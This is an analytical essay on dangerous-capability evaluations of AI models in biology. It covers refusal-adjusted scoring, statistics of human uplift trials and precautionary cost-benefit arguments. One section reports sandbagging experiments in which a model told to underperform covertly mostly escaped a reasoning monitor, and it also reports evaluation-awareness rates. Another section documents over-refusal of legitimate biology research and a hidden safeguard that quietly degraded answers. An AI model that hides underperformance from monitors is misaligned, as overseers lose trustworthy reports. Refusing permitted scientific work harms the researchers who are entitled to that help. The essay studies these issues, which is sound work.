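| Virology troubleshooting with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

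Astra's raw scores are above the threshold on two of the four tests. Counting refusals as successes raises that to three, and OpenAI used this second count when it decided to treat the model as High.

Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how the testers treat refusals and incomplete answers. Of the 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and it refused or did not fully answer the other 16. Its score is 63% (38 of 60) if those 16 count as failures, 90% (54 of 60) if they count as successes, and 86% (38 of 44) if the testers exclude them.

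Nobody can tell from these figures what the model would have scored if it had answered every question. It needed 10 of the 16 refused questions to reach 80%. Random guessing among the four options would have got it about 4, for a total of 70%. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the ones it answered, it would have got about 14 and passed easily. But the refused questions are not a random sample. They are probably the ones that sounded most dangerous, and they could also have been harder.

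OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound on performance" and also says that evaluations are a lower bound. Both can be true, because counting every refusal as a success gives the highest score the model could have achieved in that run, but a better prompt or more time might have turned some of its wrong answers into right ones. On the published protocols, for example, Astra stays below the threshold even when every refusal counts as a success, so refusals can't explain its low score, though weak elicitation still could.

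The adjustment is a sensible precaution when assessing a single model, but it is a poor way to compare models. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%, so safety training alone can make a new model look more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to those refusals.

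SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, which makes its figures hard to compare with OpenAI's. It reported 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra on the virology questions, while OpenAI reported 55.8% and 63.1% for the finished model. Much of the gap between 57.8% and 63.1% could come from the scoring rather than a difference in ability. Excluding refusals also makes a model that refuses the hardest questions appear better than it is.

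The straightforward remedy is to put the refused questions to a helpful-only model. OpenAI used such a model on most of its tests for Critical biological capability, but relied on the adjustment in its tests for High capability. This choice had limited effect here because only the tacit-knowledge test's result depends on the scoring method, and OpenAI was already considering retiring that test as too easy. Under every method, Astra scored above the threshold on one of the two tests that OpenAI did not suspect of being too easy, and below it on the other.

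### Models that recognise a test

A model could also score below its ability by noticing that it is being tested and holding back. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, given these rates and only three days of testing.

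Apollo was testing the model's conduct, so the implications for capability tests are less direct. Awareness of being tested doesn't by itself lower a score, since the model may still try to do well. It becomes a problem if the model also has a reason to underperform, such as avoiding the restrictions that a high score would bring.

To test whether Astra could hide deliberate underperformance, OpenAI instructed it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop large enough to move a model across a threshold. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, an automated monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform covertly.

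These experiments show what Astra can do when told to. They are not evidence that it held back in its biology or hacking tests, but they do reveal a gap in OpenAI's rules on sandbagging. The Preparedness Framework suggests assuming a conservative upper bound when testers detect sandbagging, and testers who miss it have no reason to make that assumption.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging directly. Another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit case. Anthropic also checked around 200 tasks for scores that had fallen during training, which might happen if a model learned to hide an ability. Scores had fallen on eight tasks, and Anthropic could explain six of the drops, for example by refusals. The other two were on weapons-related tasks with few refusals,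 and a brief investigation suggested harmless variation in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic acknowledged that subtle underperformance could easily escape these checks if the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. It thought this unlikely because a model that consistently held back would probably reveal its intention in writing at least sometimes. That argument is weaker for models that can do more without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before.

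### What an adequate elicitation statement contains

Developers have tended to name their elicitation methods without describing them in enough detail to judge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. None fully described elicitation for any of the chemical and biological tests in the study. All three cards predate the standard, so the developers had not broken a commitment to follow it, but the cards were among the most detailed available at the time.

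In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues set three requirements on elicitation. Developers should identify the exact model version they tested and any difference in ability between it and the released version, report which safeguards were active, and describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. A reader can then tell whether a low score might come from an early version of the model, a refusal or a lack of tools.

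More recent work suggests several additions:

- **The budget and the number of attempts.** *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing how the score changes with computation, and comparing old and new models at equal budgets. OpenAI did the former for one of Astra's hacking tests.
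- **The effort an attacker might make.** *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. One framework got half marks because it listed techniques such as fine-tuning but did not connect them to what an attacker could do.
- **Help with incidental failures.** *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends letting a person help a model past refusals and technical faults that have nothing to do with the ability in question. When ChatGPT Agent failed to install a protein-design program in SecureBio's tests, for example, a tester could have installed it and found out whether the model could use it.
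- **The format of the test.** OpenAI reported the same score of 59% for o1 and o3 on virology questions with one correct option each. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%, as Reed and colleagues point out. The easier format had hidden the newer model's improvement.

A good statement for Astra's tacit-knowledge test would give the numbers of correct, incorrect and refused answers, and a helpful-only model's results on the refused questions. It would also specify the tools, token limit and number of attempts, and show whether the score was still rising when testing stopped. Most of this would fit in a paragraph.

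Some details could help attackers, especially prompts that drew out dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public document, share them with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body alongside the results.

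## How much evidence it takes to rule a capability out

Even with good elicitation, a test's result depends partly on chance. If ten people use a model and all fail at a task, the model may be useless for it, or an eleventh person might have succeeded. To rule a capability out, a developer has to show that a dangerous model would probably have produced different results, which usually takes far more participants than developers have recruited.

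### When everyone fails

Suppose *n* people try a task with a model's help. Each has the same chance *p* of success, and their attempts are independent. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians exclude a success rate if it would produce such a poor result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that *n* failures leave open:

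*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large groups this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures, with no successes | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Seven failures in a row are compatible with a model that lets one person in three succeed. To exclude a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 failures in a row, and to exclude 1% it needs about 300. Rates that low still matter for weapons. If 300 people attempted an attack and each had a 1% chance, about three would succeed.

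The formula overstates the strength of the evidence when attempts are not independent. If a model gives 59 people the same wrong instruction, their failures are closer to one observation than to 59, and correcting that instruction could turn them all into successes.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, which followed Opus 4.6. Ten PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise each had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent with the model's help. Anthropic would have considered the capability notable if graders had judged even one plan both credibly executable and substantially improved by the model. No plan qualified. But ten failures exclude only success rates above 26%, and if one in ten such biologists could write a qualifying plan, a trial of ten would still produce none 35% of the time. Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts question the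 model, so its conclusion that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for novel weapons didn't rest on this trial alone.

### When some people succeed anyway

On easier tasks, some people succeed without a model, so the developer needs a comparison group. A finding of "no significant effect" then means only that the results are compatible with the model making no difference. They may also be compatible with a large difference, as in the invented trial of 40 people. The developer can rule out a difference large enough to matter only if the whole confidence interval lies below that size.

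Suppose 5% of novices succeed using the internet, and a developer wants to know whether its model raises this to 10%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% "power") at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance in the two groups. The last bracket is the size of the effect. Because it is squared, detecting a small effect takes a very large trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take only about 70 people per group.

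Even if the model made no difference, the developer would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point rise.

### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

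Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025. Together, their five tasks resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

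The models included Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, all without safety classifiers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

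In percentage points, the same counts give an interval of roughly −10 to +7. This excludes the rise from 12% to 27% that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted, but not a doubling, which would be only a few points from such a low starting point.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved much harder than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial like this would find nothing significant about 95% of the time if models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should go from 50% to about 60% confidence that there is no effect after learning only that the result was not significant.

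Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with language models grew cells successfully more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend.

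Whether a limit of 2.6 is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The trial makes a fivefold uplift improbable for mid-2025 models. The 2.6 limit is also just under the 2.8-fold cutoff that Anthropic applied to Opus 4's planning trial, but the two numbers aren't really comparable because that cutoff was for scores on written plans.

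The limit applies only to people and conditions like those in the trial. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Many were also inexperienced at using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

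The trial included Opus 4 but couldn't settle Anthropic's doubt about the model, because participants switched freely between three companies' models and the interval was wide.

### Written plans and computer tasks

Novices gain much more from models when they work on a computer than when they work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is about equal to the highest plausible effect in the laboratory. The computer trial measured accuracy while the laboratory trial measured completed procedures, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat answers on a screen as a substitute for laboratory results.

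Anthropic's own trials mostly test written work. In one for Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. A control group of only six people, who had just the internet, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

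Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The text gives no confidence intervals for these averages. But all but two participants had at least four critical failures, so the Mythos average was clearly above the cutoff, even with 12 people.

The average is a questionable measure, though, because an attack needs only one working protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. None of the 12 participants produced a complete protocol, which rules out success rates above 22%. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic describes as difficult even for experts when it involves this type of virus.

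The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from another AI developer, Reflection, makes a more serious mistake. Reflection had 20 people plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with its model Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant and that one result was an outlier, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. This doesn't follow, because comparing two models can show which helps more, but showing that neither helps would have required a group working without them. Even if all 20 plans were unworkable, that would exclude only success rates above 14%.

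The same error can make a model look more dangerous than the evidence shows. In a 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the two teams with plant disease specialists from the three without. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That may be true, but with only five teams, graders could easily have missed a real difference.

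### What more participants can't fix

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from the company's test results. The company doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how important hands-on knowledge is, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous work. Running the same tests on more people would not resolve any of these problems.

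OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the problem. To find out whether the model had reached Critical capability in biology, meaning help for experts in creating new threats or the ability to do all the engineering without people, OpenAI used four tests:

| What the model had to predict | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a gene-therapy virus will assemble properly | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
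| How mutations change the function of a human protein, SHP2 | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology. On the first test, Astra scored 0.07 below the threshold. The test had 1,100 sequences to predict, so sampling error is only about 0.05 either way, and chance is not the main concern.

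OpenAI based the first test's threshold of 0.600 on "internal and external expert guidance". For the other three tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the evolution test it also used a statistical baseline. It calls these thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set. A threshold of 0.50 on the first test would have been crossed by both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. A larger survey would give a steadier average opinion, but nobody has observed the score at which a model begins to help people design pathogens.

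In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared its models with 57 people who did the same task. A cutoff based on measured human performance is easier to defend than one based on a survey, but Anthropic still describes success on the task as "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences. Anthropic also used a survey of 16 employees in reaching one of its conclusions about automated AI research.

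The tests also differ from the dangerous activity. OpenAI's coronavirus test covers only existing viral proteins, with no new mutations, and the laboratory work behind it used viruses that could not reproduce. The evolution test is about viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges both limitations. It names creative ideation as another obstacle to creating a new threat, but none of the four tests measures that. A low score on one step would rule out dangerous help only if attackers had no other way to complete that step, and a team of experts might have specialised software for it.

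#### Leaked answers and unreliable scoring

Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished experimental data, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But a test can also reveal information about its answers while it is running, as OpenAI's retired protein test did. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and a variable name containing "single_true" revealed that exactly one would. A model that knew this could score about 20% by guessing, compared with the threshold of 30%.

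The released version of Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol. If each of the test's 492 binding sites provided one independent problem, a score of zero would rule out success rates above 0.6%, which would be far stronger statistical evidence than any of the human trials provided. But OpenAI considered the test too flawed to keep. Guessing could have scored above zero, so the result may reflect how Astra responded to the questions more than its ability to solve protein problems.

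OpenAI retired a second test, on designing DNA, because a model could get a better score by learning the scoring software's mistakes. The software predicted how well the designs would work, and nobody checked its predictions in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to drop its test of getting past DNA suppliers' screening because of similar doubts about the automatic scoring, which can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functional virus.

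Longer tests don't prevent saturation either. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on Anthropic's two long virology exercises, both above the 0.80 cutoff. A hundred more exercises of the same difficulty would probably add little evidence.

Expert judgment avoids some of these problems but can vary widely. When three chemistry experts rated, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Asking more experts would show which opinion is unusual, but not whether an expert's impression of being helped corresponds to a greater chance of making a weapon.

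Developers keep the details of their threat models secret, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, so outside readers can't check whether a proxy covers a step that attackers would find hard.

### When the results arrive too late

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial. A team of four spent much of a year setting up the trial, which then ran for eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, probably this one, and called the results ambiguous partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

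Money is a smaller obstacle than skilled staff, which METR considers harder to find. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions.

It proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to interpret the quick tests. For example, o3 was among the models in the laboratory trial and scored 44% on SecureBio's virology questions. If a new model also scores about 44%, the trial is some evidence that it wouldn't help novices much more than o3 did. A pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8%, so the trial provides little reassurance about it. This method also assumes that models with higher scores on the quick tests give more help in the laboratory, which a single trial can't establish.

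METR adds that the proposal makes sense only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back if a trial produces worrying results.

Anthropic requires ASL-3 protections for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those protections. It did not repeat the weapon planning trial for Opus 4.6, and its February risk report uses the Opus 4 results instead. This policy is efficient because a negative result for a weaker model can change which protections that model gets, but it means Anthropic learns less about how much more capable its strongest models are than Opus 4.

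Until better trials exist, a developer can defend the limited claim that working with mid-2025 models for eight weeks probably made novices at most about 2.6 times as likely to complete these laboratory tasks. It can't extend that limit to a clearly stronger model without new evidence. It has even less evidence for thresholds that involve experts designing new weapons. METR expects trials for those thresholds to be substantially harder, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

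## Reasons given for erring on the side of caution, and objections

When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs another reason to restrict it. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly argue that a mistaken "safe" finding would be far worse than a mistaken "dangerous" one. Both also want to practice using their protections before they need them, and Anthropic adds that testing takes longer the closer a model is to a threshold.

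### What the developers wrote

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states the tradeoff most plainly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A month before releasing ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), called it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make such weapons, but wanted to act early "given the stakes".

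Anthropic planned ASL-3 protections before it had tested Claude Opus 4, and gave practice as its reason. OpenAI similarly ran early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, which it considered below High, and used the experience to improve its software and fix problems in its human review process.

There is some evidence that practice helps. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth as much computing power as the paper's baseline system. But the benefit of practice doesn't depend on whether the model is dangerous, so it would justify a trial of the protections even on a model known to be safe. It also gives no reason to keep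 the protections on once they work well.

In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic gave the time that testing takes as a reason for caution. While testing continues, a developer can delay the release, release the model with protections, or release it without them. A long wait favours protections only if a mistake in the meantime would have serious consequences, so this reason depends on the argument about the consequences of mistakes.

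### The cost argument as arithmetic

Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing, *e* the share of that harm the protections would prevent, and *C* their cost. The protections are worthwhile if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a model above the threshold would, without protections, add a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic costing $10 trillion. *L* is then $10 billion a year. The protections would prevent 60% of this harm and cost $60 million a year, including the value of any research they block. The break-even chance is

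*p* = *C* ÷ (*L* × *e*) = $60 million ÷ $6 billion = 1%

One of the developer's experts might put *p* at 5% and another at 60%, and the tests might not show who is closer. Both figures are well above 1%, so both experts would favor the protections. They would need better tests only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 1%, such as 0.5% and 2%. The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in cost. Unnecessary protections waste $60 million, while leaving them off a dangerous model costs a net $5.94 billion, 99 times as much.

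*L* is also a guess, however, so the uncertainty remains. A sceptic who puts the yearly chance of that pandemic at 1 in 50,000 gets an *L* of $200 million and a break-even chance of 50%. At that level the experts' disagreement matters again. Saying "we cannot rule it out" is therefore not enough to justify protections, and the developer also has to show that the harm would be large.

The arithmetic doesn't justify every protection either. Suppose blocking all biology questions would raise *e* from 0.6 to 0.7 and raise the yearly cost from $60 million to $1 billion. The extra blocking would cost another $940 million and, if the model were dangerous, prevent another $1 billion of harm, so it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 94%. A developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous should therefore readily adopt cheap protections but require good evidence before adding expensive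 ones.

No developer publishes these quantities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how companies use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers have published figures related only to parts of *e* and *C*, such as how much dangerous content OpenAI's monitor caught or what Anthropic's classifiers cost to run.

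In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate expected harm from outside. For hacking, they calculated that public access to a capable model would add about $68 billion of harm a year, using many inputs they chose themselves. Their starting figure for global cybercrime is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the result stays above their $1 billion reference figure across that range. If access is limited to trusted users, whether the harm exceeds $1 billion depends on the inputs. They gave no number for biology because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to base one on. This lack of data is a fair reason not to publish a precise *L*, but a developer could still publish a range, or the break-even probability it had in mind.

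### The precautionary principle

Environmental and health regulators have argued about this kind of decision for decades, using the term "precautionary principle." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stricter and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. OpenAI's reasoning resembles the Rio version. Anthropic's 2025 rule is closer to Wingspread because it required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold.

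The standard criticism comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Lengthy drug testing protects patients from unsafe medicines, but some people die whom earlier approval would have saved. A filter on biology questions could likewise delay a vaccine. Sunstein did not object to the weak version, and accepted that even a low risk may justify regulation.

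According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe threats, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are often far from equal. The inequality above addresses Sunstein's point by counting the delayed vaccine in *C*. But the principle may then seem to add nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* treats this as part of a basic challenge, in which critics call the principle either empty or irrational, depending on the interpretation.

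An alternative, "maximin", is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit it to cases where, among other conditions, the decision-makers care little about the benefits they give up. That condition is hard to meet for models that might help develop medicines.

Precautionary designations resemble a practice in toxicology. To set a safe dose for people, regulators usually divide the dose that animals tolerate by 100. The factor of 100 is a default that regulators use until they have better information, not a finding that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. The designation "treated as High" is a default in the same way.

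### Blocked research

The best-documented objection is that precautions obstruct legitimate scientists. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones.

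Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which seemed to react to the wording of a request before the model had examined the biology. One legitimate task involved molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. A hazardous one involved producing an unnamed protein that only the attached file revealed to be toxic. Filters that block legitimate requests and allow hazardous ones both raise *C* and lower *e*. The test was hard, however, because alarming words were common in the legitimate tasks and rare in the hazardous ones.

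*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. By its measure, Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than its predecessors at separating riskier prompts from harmless ones, and no better at catching the riskiest.

These figures can be consistent with the 0.05% of real traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused, because few users are biologists. If one request in 1,000 came from professional biologists and the filter blocked half of those, the overall refusal rate would be 0.05%. A company could truthfully report that rate while its product was nearly useless to virologists.

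*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how its author turned to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help designing a Lassa fever vaccine, after Nigeria's government called for one, and objects that safeguards were restricting such work. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes more than a year of refusals and argues that they most affect scientists in countries such as Brazil, where laboratories have fewer other resources. Two posts can't show how common the problem is, but an average refusal rate would hide the uneven effect that the second describes.

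In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, which suggests that much of the blocking was avoidable, though perhaps not at launch. Anthropic argued that building a precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked questions go to Claude Opus 5, so users still get help, but from a weaker model. Even after the update, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a programme to give vetted life scientists access to its strongest models was only starting to enrol people.

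Users can at least report a block they can see. Fable 5 originally had another safeguard that, without telling users, made it less effective on requests about developing advanced AI. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible (Willison 2026, quoting WIRED). A hidden limit makes *C* almost impossible to measure because the users it affects don't know about it.

### Problems with the label

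A precautionary label can become routine, as OpenAI's biological label did. Anterola and colleagues trace Anthropic's label from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. But the protections still work after the label becomes routine, and keeping them is correct as long as *p* stays above the break-even chance.

Another worry is that cautious wording understates what the evidence already shows. The card for Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, gives this some support. Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave the significant help described in its threshold for novel weapons, if that threshold was taken "at face value". But the company concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. It also found the lower threshold too loosely defined to judge with confidence. Some of the doubt was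 therefore about what the threshold meant, which further testing of the model could not resolve. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but a plain "cannot rule out" would not have told readers which kind of doubt the company had.

Critics can also object that nobody could prove such a finding wrong. Years without an attack would not disprove it. In the invented example, a dangerous model without protections causes a pandemic in only one year in 1,000, so a year without one should lower a *p* of 20% only to 19.98%. Tests can provide stronger evidence, and Anthropic used them to rule out the need for ASL-3 in Claude Sonnet 4. The objection does apply when a developer never specifies what result would overturn its finding, as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent.

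### Rivals without protections

Protections on one company's model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse, and three models failed to refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic accept the general point. OpenAI wrote that not all organisations would take the same precautions, and Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem".

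Rival models without safeguards lower *e* in this calculation. If nine in ten attackers could switch to an equally capable one, *e* would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 and the break-even chance would rise from 1% to 10%. The expert who put *p* at 60% would still favour protections, but the one who put it at 5% no longer would.

The objection is weakest when a developer's model is well ahead, because a rival's model may give poor answers even if it refuses nothing. Protections may also spread to rivals. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and reports that some companies now use comparable filters against biological weapons. But the labels don't show whether a model is still ahead or whether rivals have added protections. OpenAI defines its High threshold relative to the tools of 2021, so a model can keep the label after its rivals have caught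 up and the protections have lost much of their value.

### A weak case for everyone else

When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic planned to protect its own products and hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. In February 2026, it acknowledged that this effort to persuade others had mostly failed. Its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and the company wrote that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

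A company deciding about its own model can see all the test results, use its own estimate of the harm and accept the cost of precautions itself. If it considers them worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger, it doesn't need much evidence. A government considering whether to impose the same cost on every developer sees redacted results and may have a much lower estimate of the harm. It may also suspect the company's motives, since businesses use precautionary arguments against competitors. Sunstein cites European farmers who invoked precaution against American rivals that grew genetically modified crops. Outsiders are therefore likely to ask for proof of danger, which a "cannot rule out" finding doesn't provide.

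This matters more at higher capability levels. Anthropic could implement ASL-3 protections alone, but warned that later protections might be impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

Uncertainty is only part of the explanation. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Governments do sometimes act on unproven risks, as the Rio Declaration urges. If a developer published its range for *p*, its estimate of the harm and the resulting break-even chance, governments could accept or dispute those figures without the developer first having to prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic instead changed its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the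 whole industry.

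## Cyber capability: from cannot rule out to confirmed

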